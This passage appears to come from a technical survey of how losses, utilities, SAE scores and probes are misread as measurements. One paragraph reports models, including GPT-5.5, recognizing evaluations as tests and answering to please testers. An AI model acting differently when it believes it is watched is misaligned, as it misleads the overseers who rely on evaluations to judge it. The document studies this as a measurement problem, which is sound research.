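A good fit shows that one ranking accounts for most of the choices, but not that the model wants anything. A program that always picked the alphabetically first option would fit perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and found that the fitted utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its outcomes in more capable models. A good fit to choices between guaranteed outcomes does not ensure this result. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent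 of the time, so the utilities predict some free choices but miss many.

The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across seven languages, different phrasings, typing errors, option labels and long programming contexts. This rules out explanations such as a preference for a particular option letter. But a model can easily achieve a strong correlation over a varied list by consistently ranking very different outcomes, such as placing falling poverty above a kayak. The correlation is therefore little evidence of how consistently the model ranks outcomes that are nearly tied.

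The paper's best-known results depend on such close comparisons. The team computed *exchange rates* by fitting a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N units of each good, such as lives saved in one country, and finding the quantities at which two goods have equal utility. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If two curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is exp(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their constants. When a is 0.5, a difference of 1.15 gives a rate of ten to one, and an error of 0.3 in that difference would nearly double or halve the rate. A small effect of wording could therefore change the reported rate considerably while hardly affecting the correlation across all outcomes.

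The order of the options had a clearer effect. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to choose A whatever the options were, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models use a fixed letter to express indifference. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, which they found made the utilities fit much better. This improvement justifies averaging, but it does not show why the models favour a letter, because averaging would improve the fit whether or not the bias expressed indifference. A weak preference hidden by a strong letter bias would also become an even split.

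It is also unclear whose utilities these are. In a related experiment, the team instructed a language model to answer as various US politicians. The fitted utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. One line in the prompt was thus enough to change the preferences. Without such an instruction, the utilities may belong to the assistant character that the model learned to play. Users interact with that character, so its preferences matter, but they need not be a fixed property of the network.

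Fine-tuning can also change the answers. The team trained a small Llama model on about 10,000 questions to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. But in open-ended questions, the model chose its highest-utility option 30.0 percent of the time, down from 36.6 percent before training. Reading the new forced choices as new values would therefore have given little basis for predicting what the model would choose freely.

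Models can also recognize when they are being tested, which makes their choices harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues show selected transcripts in which models, including GPT-5.5, identified a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and answered accordingly. A sample question in *Utility Engineering* asks whether to save OpenAI's model weights from deletion or a child from a terminal illness, which looks at least as much like a test. A model could answer such questions by guessing what the tester wants to see. Its choices would then fit a utility function well and stay the same across wordings, but they would reflect its beliefs about the tester rather than its own goals.

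## Losses read as measurements of what they are named after

People mistake losses, like rewards, for measurements. Researchers often start from a quantity they care about, such as the accuracy of a prediction or the distance between two distributions, and derive a loss that a computer can minimize. The loss usually keeps the quantity's name, but it can fall during training without the quantity improving.

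An *auxiliary loss* is a loss that developers add to the real goal, or use in its place, because it helps training. Researchers also call it a *surrogate loss* if it replaces the goal. For example, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, trained agents to play 3D games and also to predict what they would see later. Predictions earned no points, but after a billion frames the agents played much better in four of the five games. The evidence that the auxiliary loss helped was the agents' scores, not the value of the loss.

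Arguments about this kind of inference have centred on the Bellman error, the critic loss of Wasserstein GANs, and InfoNCE. The main refutations date from 2019 to 2022, and the argument about InfoNCE continues.

### Bellman error and the accuracy of a value function

To check a value function directly, developers need to know the returns that the policy really obtains, which they often can't observe. The *Bellman equation* offers an indirect check. For the true value function of a policy,

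Q(s, a) = E[r + γQ(s′, a′)],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's next action. Only the true value function satisfies the equation for every state and action. The *Bellman error* of an estimate is the difference between the two sides, while its *value error* is the difference between the estimate and the true value.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, with a discount factor of 0.99. The true value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A network that outputs 200 everywhere is wrong by 100, but the right side of the Bellman equation is 1 + 0.99 × 200 = 199, so the network's Bellman error is only 1.

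In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022), Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues explain this with a simple identity. The Bellman error equals the value error at the current step minus γ times the expected value error at the next step. If both value errors have the same sign, they largely cancel. A noisy network whose estimates are too high or too low by 1 at random has a Bellman error of size 0.01 when two successive errors have the same sign and 1.99 when they have opposite signs. The average size is 1, the same as for the network above, which is wrong by 100.

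With a discount factor of 0.99, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 can occur with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that, for any task, there are pairs of value functions in which the less accurate one has the smaller Bellman error. These results hold even if the developer can compute the Bellman error for every state and action.

Real datasets are incomplete, so a network can have zero Bellman error on the data and still give the wrong values. Suppose every reward is 0, so every true value is 0 too, and the data contains a single step from state A to state B. With a discount factor of 0.99, a network that outputs 99 for A and 100 for B satisfies the Bellman equation exactly at A, because 0.99 × 100 = 99. So does a network that outputs 990 and 1,000. If the data leaves out any step that the policy might take later, infinitely many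 wrong value functions have zero Bellman error on the data. A network can also have a large Bellman error at a state whose value it gets exactly right. If it outputs 0 for A and −100 for B, its error at A is 99, although the true value of A is 0.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters in five simulated robot tasks by comparing methods for learning the value function of an expert policy. *Bellman residual minimization* reduces the Bellman error directly by adjusting the estimates on both sides of the Bellman equation. *Fitted Q-evaluation* holds the right side fixed, trains the left side to match it, and then updates the right side. A third method fits the returns that the policy actually obtained. The simulations contained no randomness, so they could compute the Bellman error exactly.

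Direct minimization gave the lowest Bellman errors but typically the highest value errors on a million steps of the policy's own behaviour. The team then repeated the experiment with data from noisier versions of the policy. In the noisiest version, half of the actions were completely random and the rest had large random noise added. The table shows two of the tasks, with Bellman errors as averages of squares and value errors as fractions of the average true value.

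| Task and data | Direct minimization: Bellman error / value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error / value error |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, policy's own behaviour | 0.96 / 0.03 | 38.96 / 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noisiest data | 0.09 / 0.50 | 144.04 / 0.25 |
| Humanoid, policy's own behaviour | 1.11 / 0.06 | 45.58 / 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noisiest data | 0.07 / 0.63 | 483.69 / 0.10 |

In the last row, direct minimization's Bellman error is almost 7,000 times smaller than fitted Q-evaluation's, but its value error is about six times larger. The noisy data also lowered direct minimization's Bellman error in both tasks while making its estimates much worse. Fitted Q-evaluation was more accurate across all the noisy datasets, so picking the function with the lower Bellman error would have meant picking the worse one.

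The Bellman error still has uses. On data from the policy itself, it puts an upper limit on the average value error, and Fujimoto and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two errors among functions trained by the same algorithm. They suggest that such functions have similar biases, so the cancellation affects them similarly. A developer can therefore learn something about the value error from a falling Bellman error within one such run, but not from comparing the Bellman errors of two algorithms.

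The loss in fitted Q-evaluation was no more closely related to value error than the Bellman error was. Each round of training has a new target, so the loss measures how well the network matches the current target, not whether that target is right. The critics in the first section had the same weakness.

Some older theoretical work recommended the Bellman error for choosing between value functions. By 2022, several studies of choosing policies from recorded data had found it a weak guide, and many deep reinforcement learning algorithms already used fixed targets. The most reliable check is to run the policy and compare the value estimates with the returns, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did for language models. Running the policy can be too dangerous or expensive, but no statistic computed from an incomplete dataset can fully replace this check, because a value function can have zero Bellman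 error on that data and still have arbitrarily large value errors.

### The Wasserstein critic and image quality

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator tries to tell these images from real ones. In the original 2014 version, the discriminator's loss gives an estimate of the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, a measure of how different the distributions of generated and real images are. This divergence reaches its maximum, log 2 or about 0.69, whenever the two distributions don't overlap. A generator whose images are almost right can therefore get the same value as one that produces noise.

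*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If all the real data lies at 0 on a line and all the generated data lies at 3, the Wasserstein distance is 3. It falls smoothly to 0 as the generated data approaches the real data, whereas the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at log 2 until the two coincide.

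Computing the distance directly is impractical for images, but a theorem gives another formula for it:

W = max over f of (E_real[f(x)] − E_generated[f(x)]),

where f can be any function whose slope never exceeds 1. In the example, f(x) = −x averages 0 on the real data and −3 on the generated data, so the difference is 3. Wasserstein GANs train a network, called the critic, to play the role of f. If the critic's slope could go up to 10, the same formula would give 30. Arjovsky and colleagues limited the slope by keeping the critic's weights in a small range, but this leaves the exact limit unknown.

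"Wasserstein GAN" described the critic's loss as "a meaningful loss metric" that tracks the quality of the images. In two runs that trained generators to produce pictures of bedrooms, the loss fell as the pictures improved. In another run, where training had failed, both stayed the same. The estimate of the Jensen-Shannon divergence from an ordinary GAN showed no such relationship and sometimes rose while the pictures were getting better. The critic's loss was therefore an advantage for developers, who had previously had to look at samples to find out whether training was working.

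Arjovsky and colleagues also wrote in the paper that they were not proposing a new way to evaluate generative models. They warned that the unknown slope limit makes it hard to compare models with different critics, and that a critic of limited size may be far from the best possible f. Many later researchers ignored these warnings. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) list papers and teaching materials based on the assumption that the critic approximates the distance accurately, including some of their own earlier work. Other researchers had trained critics specifically to estimate Wasserstein distances.

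Stanczuk and colleagues tested a widely used version of the Wasserstein GAN that limits the critic's slope with a penalty. They trained a critic for 300,000 steps on two fixed sets of 10,000 small photographs, for which an exact algorithm gave a distance of 41.21. This was a much easier task than normal training, where the critic gets about ten steps or fewer before the generator changes. Even after they corrected for the critic's slope, its estimate was only about a tenth of the true distance, so an unknown scale can't account for the failure. In a two-dimensional problem, where the critic should have had little difficulty, the true distance was still 6.92 times the corrected loss at the end of training.

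Another experiment compared the penalty method with one that estimates the distance between batches of images very accurately. When both were trained on photographs of faces, the accurate method produced blurry faces, while the penalty method, which estimates the distance inaccurately, produced realistic ones. The penalty method's loss did not fall even as its faces improved. Stanczuk and colleagues explain that this loss reflects how the generator is doing relative to the critic, so it can stay flat if both networks improve at the same rate.

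The blurriness arises because, in a space with many dimensions, two random samples are usually further from each other than either is from the average. For example, points from a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions lie about 10 units from the centre but about 14 units from each other. Similarly, a batch that repeated the average face had a mean distance of 47.91 from batches of real faces, and a batch of typical faces found by clustering had a distance of 39.44. A batch of real faces was further than either from other real batches. Minimizing this distance would therefore favour blurry averages over perfect samples.

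Part of the problem comes from using small batches, since the true Wasserstein distance between a distribution and itself is zero. Larger batches are not a solution, because even for simple data in 20 dimensions, Stanczuk and colleagues extrapolated that an accuracy of 0.1 would require more than 10²⁰ samples. They suspect the distance would be unsuitable for images in any case, because it compares pixels. Two photographs of one person in different light can be further apart than photographs of two different people in the same light. When they used a related distance that needs far fewer samples, the generated images were still blurry.

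There is strong evidence that the critic does not measure the Wasserstein distance, but the claim in the paper's title, that the method works *because* of this failure, is less certain. The experiments show that minimizing an accurate distance between batches gives poor images. Nobody could test the true distance between the full distributions, which a perfect generator would reduce to zero. The penalty on the critic's slope may also help for other reasons, since Stanczuk and colleagues found that limiting the slope also improved an ordinary GAN, where the limit has nothing to do with what the loss is supposed to measure.

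The two papers do not directly contradict each other about whether the loss follows image quality, because they used different versions of the method and different images. The loss can correlate with image quality in some runs even when its estimate of the distance has a large error. A developer can use the loss curve to notice that a run has collapsed, but should not use it to decide which of two generators is better. Most image generators now use diffusion models instead of GANs, and researchers commonly assess image quality with a separate measure, such as the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares features of real and generated images. FID has its own validity problems, but the generator has not been trained against it.

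### InfoNCE and mutual information

*Contrastive learning* trains a network to produce useful representations of unlabeled data. For example, the network might receive the top half of a photograph and K bottom halves, only one of which comes from the same photograph. It scores each candidate, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The loss, which van den Oord and colleagues named InfoNCE, is the negative logarithm of the correct candidate's probability.

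They connected this loss to *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = E[log(p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y)))].

If X and Y are independent, the ratio is always 1 and the mutual information is 0. If Y is an exact copy of a coin toss X, the ratio is 0.5/(0.5 × 0.5) = 2, so the mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). Van den Oord and colleagues showed that

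I(X; Y) ≥ log K − loss.

Reducing the loss therefore raises a lower bound on the mutual information, and many researchers concluded that contrastive learning works by maximizing this information. The learned representations were useful. A simple classifier using them identified the right speech sound in recordings 64.6 percent of the time, compared with 39.7 percent using standard audio features.

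#### Why the estimate stops at log K

The estimate on the right side of the inequality can't exceed log K, because the correct candidate's probability can't exceed 1 and so the loss can't fall below 0. With 256 candidates, the limit is 5.55 nats. Suppose both halves of every photograph carry the same serial number, one of a million equally likely numbers. The halves then share at least log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. A network that always picked the right half with complete confidence would still give an estimate of 5.55. With 512 candidates, the same performance would give 6.24.

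According to *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021), natural images probably share more than log K nats, which is one reason developers used large batches or stored earlier examples as extra candidates. *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that in such cases a powerful network's estimate should get close to log K after a few passes through the data. A developer who saw the estimate level off might conclude that the network had extracted all the shared information, when the estimate had only reached the limit set by the number of candidates.

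Other estimators have a related limit. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can reliably guarantee a lower bound much above 2 log N + 5 nats from N samples. For 10,000 samples, the limit is about 23 nats.

Reading the InfoNCE loss as a measurement of mutual information is more reasonable when there is little information to measure. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) applies InfoNCE to a physics problem in which the mutual information is at most a few bits, so the ceiling on the estimate is not a concern. The estimate still falls short of the true value with any finite number of candidates. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues proved a tighter limit in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025). If the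 true value is 2 bits, the estimate can't exceed 1.19 bits with four candidates or 1.93 bits with 64, though the second figure may be close enough for many purposes.

The individual scores are also ambiguous. The loss is lowest when each pair's score is log(p(y|x)/p(y)) + c(x), where c(x) can be any function of x. Like a prompt offset, c(x) cancels, so the loss does not determine it. A pair can therefore score higher than another pair with a different x without having more in common.

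#### Better estimates without better representations

The explanation of why contrastive learning works would still hold if raising the mutual information were what made the representations better. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues tested that idea on images of handwritten digits in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019). They trained networks on the top and bottom halves of each image, then measured how well a simple classifier could identify the digit from the representation of the top half. Given the raw pixels instead, the classifier was right about 85 percent of the time.

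The most telling experiment used networks whose output can always be converted back into the input exactly. Such a network preserves all the information in its input, so the mutual information between the two representations is the same whatever its parameters are. Yet the estimated mutual information and the classifier's accuracy both rose during training, and an increase in the actual mutual information can't explain either. Other reversible networks, trained to make the classifier's task as hard as possible, also preserved all the information but gave worse results than raw pixels. Lossless compression of an image file would probably have a similar effect, since the compressed file has the same content in a form that a simple classifier can't easily use.

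Networks that were free to discard information gave further evidence against the mutual information explanation. They started out reversible but became harder to reverse as the estimate rose. Tschannen and colleagues also varied the part of the system that scores the pairs. Larger scoring networks reached higher estimates of mutual information, but the classifier identified more digits from representations trained with simpler ones. Even when the estimates were matched, the choice of network architecture affected the representations more than the choice of estimator.

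These experiments were small and used half-images of digits, but the result with reversible networks does not depend on scale. It proves that an estimate can rise when the quantity it estimates does not, though it leaves open how far this explains the success of larger systems. In the same year, *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) did not settle whether maximizing mutual information was better than other ways of learning without labels.

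Ryu and colleagues repaired the estimator. They added an option, sometimes the correct one, that means "none of these candidates belongs to x". Adding a constant to all the scores would now make the network choose a candidate too often, so the loss determines the constant. In their tests, the repaired method gave the most accurate estimates of mutual information, but it did not improve how well the representations worked in later tasks. They conclude that contrastive learning benefits from learning how much more likely pairs are to occur together than by chance, whether or not the average gives an accurate estimate of mutual information.

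Bizeul, Schölkopf and Allen (2024) offer a different explanation in *A Probabilistic Model behind Self-Supervised Learning*, in which contrastive losses move the representations of related images together and keep unrelated ones apart. The loss therefore rewards a network for discarding whatever distinguishes two versions of the same image, such as orientation or colour. When they trained decoders to reconstruct images from several kinds of representation, those from contrastive methods had lost much of this detail. Someone who took a low InfoNCE loss to mean that a representation contained most of the information in an image might use that representation for a task, such as locating an object, that depends on what the network discarded.

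#### The information view in 2025

Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*, defend a weaker version of the original idea. Starting from another lower bound on mutual information, they derive two general training recipes and show that many popular methods fit one or the other. One term of the bound rewards similar representations for two versions of the same image, and the other penalizes similar representations for unrelated images. Without the second term, a network can satisfy the first by giving every image the same representation.

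Some successful methods have no such second term. Sabby and colleagues argue that other components serve the same purpose, including a small network called a *predictor*. When they removed the second term from their own simple method, its representations became useless, but adding a predictor restored good performance. They also tracked three estimates of mutual information for eight methods, and the estimates all tended to rise during training.

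They use these estimates only to look for trends and do not compare values from different estimators. This caution is justified because one of their estimates scores pairs by cosine similarity, which always lies between −1 and 1, so the estimate can never exceed 2 nats however much information the images share. Rising curves are also weak evidence for the theory, since Tschannen and colleagues saw the same rise when the mutual information could not change.

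The experiment with the predictor is better evidence that something has to keep the representations apart. But Bizeul and colleagues also expect this, and they don't consider mutual information the fundamental mechanism, so the result doesn't decide between the two explanations.

Sabby and colleagues report the clearest evidence against using mutual information to choose a method. Among the four methods that fit their first recipe, their own had the highest estimates under all three measures. The table shows how often a simple classifier identified the image from the representations.

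| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their method (highest estimated information) | 88.6% | 33.3% | 70.7% |
| SimSiam | 89.7% | 19.2% | 78.2% |
| BYOL | 91.3% | 32.8% | 81.1% |
| MoCo-v3 | 91.1% | 32.2% | 76.9% |

Sabby and colleagues' method came last on two of the three datasets, although smaller batches may explain part of the gap on ImageNet100. They conclude that mutual information is "a foundation rather than the ultimate objective". They think maximizing it is necessary to keep the representations from becoming useless, but not sufficient to make them good.

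This retreats considerably from the view that a representation is better simply because it has more mutual information. Supporters and critics now agree that researchers should judge representations by how well they work in downstream tasks. The original inequality is still used; *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025), for instance, presents InfoNCE as a lower bound that becomes tighter with larger batches. That use is sound as long as nobody mistakes the bound for the mutual information itself. If a lower bound rises from 2 to 4 nats, the mutual information is at least 4 nats, but it may have been 10 throughout.

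### Why a good training signal can measure poorly

Gradient descent uses only the slope of a loss near the current parameters. The loss can have the wrong value, or even be lowest at the wrong place, as long as the steps lead to a better network. A measurement has to meet a stricter standard, because people use it to compare systems that differ in other ways. InfoNCE can help a network learn to match photographs even if its estimate of mutual information is 8 nats too low. But if two networks were trained with different numbers of candidates, the difference between their estimates may come entirely from the ceiling that the number of candidates sets on each estimate.

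The original derivations were largely correct, but each came with conditions. The value function is guaranteed to be accurate if the Bellman error is zero for every step the policy might take. The critic's loss equals the Wasserstein distance if the critic is the best function with a slope of at most 1. InfoNCE comes close to the mutual information if the scores are nearly optimal and there are many more candidates than the amount of information requires. In practice, developers have incomplete data, imperfect critics and limited batches, and they can't tell from a falling loss whether the conditions hold.

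Minimizing a loss further can make it a worse measure of what it is named after. Directly minimizing the Bellman error produced value functions whose errors cancelled, and larger scoring networks raised the mutual information estimate while the representations got worse. Developers of *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activations into simpler parts, face a similar question when they use a training loss to judge whether those parts are meaningful.

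The documented mistakes in these cases are mostly scientific. Researchers relied on the critic as a measure of distance, explained contrastive learning by a quantity that could stay constant while the representations improved, and recommended the Bellman error for selecting models. The experiments show how such readings could lead a developer to choose a worse value function or representation, but none of these papers reports that reading a loss this way caused a deployed system to do harm.

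## How to test what a learned quantity encodes

Researchers interpreted the Wasserstein critic's loss as a distance, and InfoNCE as mutual information, well before anyone tested those interpretations thoroughly. The tests that exposed the errors also work on other learned quantities, and a developer can run the easier ones before relying on a number. The table lists the tests roughly in order of effort, although for a large network, collecting labels may take less effort than retraining.

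| Test | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List the changes that leave the loss the same | Training does not fix the part of the number that the decision uses | Whether the fixed part has the supposed meaning |
| Retrain with other seeds and settings | The number depends on incidental details of the run | Whether all the runs share an error |
| Move a constraint's limit and measure the return | The multiplier is not the price | Whether the cost measures harm |
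| Compare with outside labels | The number is a poor guide to this decision | Whether it works on other data |
| Run a null model | The same evidence appears without the property | Whether some other property explains the result |
| Intervene | Behaviour does not depend on the quantity | Whether the quantity has the right name |

### The reading and the decision

Before running any of these tests, the developer has to write down the interpretation and the decision that depends on it. "The score measures safety" is too vague to test, but "Responses that score below 0 are probably unsafe, so we will block them" is specific enough. The decision determines which errors matter. A review queue needs only a good ranking, while a fixed cutoff also requires a given score to mean the same thing for every prompt. It helps to decide in advance which results would count against the interpretation, because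 people can explain away almost any result afterwards.

The first test needs only a short calculation. The developer lists the changes that leave the loss the same, such as adding an offset to all the scores for one prompt, applies them, and checks whether the decision changes. If it does, low training loss is no evidence for the decision. The number may still be useful, but the evidence has to come from something other than the loss. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, for example, compared average reward scores with human ratings and found the averages useful.

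### Training again

If the data determines a quantity, training again with a different random seed should give roughly the same result. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan tested this on reward scores in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), using about 50,000 preference pairs. To save computing time, they partly trained one reward model, froze the language model inside it, and trained ten separate final layers on top. The ten scores for the same response typically had a standard deviation of about 2 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88 percent chance of being preferred.

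Offsets cannot explain all of this disagreement, because the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses also varied. Banerjee and colleagues conclude from this that the layers had learned different preferences, but two layers can give gaps of different sizes and still rank every pair the same way. The ten layers also trained on the same batches for only half a pass through the data, so much of the disagreement may come from their starting values. It is safer to compare the decisions that follow from the scores. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained small reward models without changing the configuration, 15 to 19 percent of the pairs of responses to the same prompt changed order.

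Agreement between training runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the runs can share an error. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that performed about equally well on data like their training data. On other data they disagreed, especially if their underlying language models came from different pretraining runs. When one model ranked an answer highest, others from the same pretraining run tended to overrate it too. Repeating only the reward-model training, from the same pretrained model, would not have revealed this shared error.

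### Comparing the number with what it should predict

A multiplier is supposed to predict how much the return changes when the limit changes, so the direct test is to change the limit and measure the return. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run with a cost limit of 25 ends with a multiplier of 0.4. The developer trains ten policies with a limit of 20 and ten with a limit of 30, and their average returns are 45 and 55. The return therefore rises by about 1 for each unit added to the limit. If returns vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of this estimate is 0.22, so 0.4 is probably wrong.

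With limits of 24 and 26, the same twenty runs would give a standard error of 1.1, too large to distinguish a price of 0.4 from 0 or from 1. A wider gap reduces the noise but makes the estimate less accurate if the price changes with the limit. Loosening and tightening a limit can have different prices, so a careful developer measures each separately.

For most other quantities, the equivalent test is to compare them with labels from outside the training process. The comparison should match the decision the quantity will be used for. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose among nine scorers in two ways, by how accurately the scorers compared responses to the same prompt and by the quality of the responses the scorers selected from many prompts. On new prompts, the second method led to selections rated 0.040 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. This small gain disappeared when they dropped the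 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. Such prompts don't affect accuracy within prompts, but their responses can still be selected.

### A null model for sparse autoencoders

A *null model* is a system known to lack the property in question. If a measure gives it the same score as the real system, the score is not evidence of the property. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), a popular tool for studying what a language model represents.

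At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. An SAE is a small network that approximates this list as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. For activations h, it computes

z = TopK(Wh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c,

where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each entry of z measures how active one feature is, and the matching column of D is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimizes the squared distance between h and ĥ. In the main experiments of Heap and colleagues, the dictionary had 64 times as many features as h has entries, and 32 features were active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature matches a concept the model uses, but the loss measures only how well a few features reconstruct the activations.

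An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of features, so researchers score them automatically. A language model reads texts in which a feature is active and writes an explanation of the feature. Given that explanation and texts with some tokens marked, it then judges whether the marks show where the feature was active. The AUROC of these judgments is the feature's interpretability score.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with four altered versions:

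- the model as it was before any training;
- a copy in which random numbers, with the same mean and variance, replaced every weight matrix;
- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens;
- a control that kept all the trained weights but received fresh random noise instead of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different vector every time.

In the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for the trained and randomized versions. In the smallest model, the randomized versions had clearly lower interpretability scores than the trained version. In the models where Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on ten times as much data, the results were similar.

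A randomized model has learned nothing about language, but it still turns the same word into similar activations each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature for that word, and a language model can explain the feature. This would explain why the control failed, since its noise removes that consistency. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues also found that random networks can preserve or even increase sparse structure in their inputs. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

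Features from the trained and randomized models did differ in how many different tokens they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 if a feature is active on only one token and about 2.1 if its activity is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there were more abstract. In randomized models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

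The written explanations could obscure this difference. One feature from layer 20 of a randomized model was explained as representing people or entities with authority, but in its three strongest examples it was active on the token "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". Average scores also didn't show that only the trained model had features that responded to many tokens and matched their explanations well. In randomized models, features that responded to many tokens tended to have poor explanations.

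Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE's features come from learned computation. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing meaningful in trained models, and they cite earlier work in which trained models did stand out, including a study of one-layer language models and another of models trained on chess. They tested one model family on one collection of text, and they treat entropy as a rough indication of abstractness.

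### Choosing the null model and checking the features

Heap and colleagues randomized the language model, whereas Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept trained language models and fixed parts of the SAE at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. The activations still came from a trained model, so they did contain information about the concepts. The result undermines the claim that the SAE has found the model's own features, but not the claim that the model represents the concepts.

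Korznikov and colleagues also tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of the test, all four reconstructed about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent.

Claims based on the same tool can differ in whether they pass a null test. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAEs to check predictions about clinical trials, SAE features detected 58 attributes, while a random dictionary of the same size detected 19. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), an SAE detected traces of fine-tuning, but so did a set of random directions. The paper therefore does not present the result as evidence about SAE features, though the SAE can still be used to detect fine-tuning with little compute.

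Retraining an SAE can show which of its features depend on the random seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. These unstable features contributed little to reconstruction and often responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. Yet together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so the data largely determined the region but not the individual unstable features within it. An overseer who attached a meaning to one of them might not find it after the SAE was retrained, even though the language model was unchanged.

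### Probes and control tasks

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. A flexible probe can succeed by learning the task itself, relying little on what the model has learned. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this *control task*.

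The probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of a language model called ELMo. A linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer were almost equally accurate, at 97.2 and 97.3 percent. On the control task they scored 71.2 and 92.8 percent, so their selectivity was 26.0 and 4.5 points. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, at 97.2 against 96.6 percent, but less selective, at 26.0 against 31.4 points.

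Control tasks also have weaknesses. A control task always gives "love" the same label, although the word can be a noun or a verb in English. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the task unnatural and rewards pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective because it got 74.48 percent of the random labels right, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the most selective one. Low selectivity means that we cannot tell what the probe relied on, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, so it does not show that a property is absent.

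A good control targets the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a chain of reasoning would recover the right answer. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing position alone. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so they were detecting more than position.

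### Decodable information that the model does not use

Even a selective probe shows only that activations contain information about a property, which the model may never use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied models that complete sequences of brackets. After "( [", the next closing bracket has to be "]", because "[" is the most recent bracket still open. Probes could decode the most recent open bracket, how many brackets were open, and a measure of distance. Removing the activation directions for the number of open brackets and the distance hardly affected performance, but blocking attention to the most recent open bracket destroyed it. The two interventions differ, so their effects are not strictly comparable, but the contrast is large.

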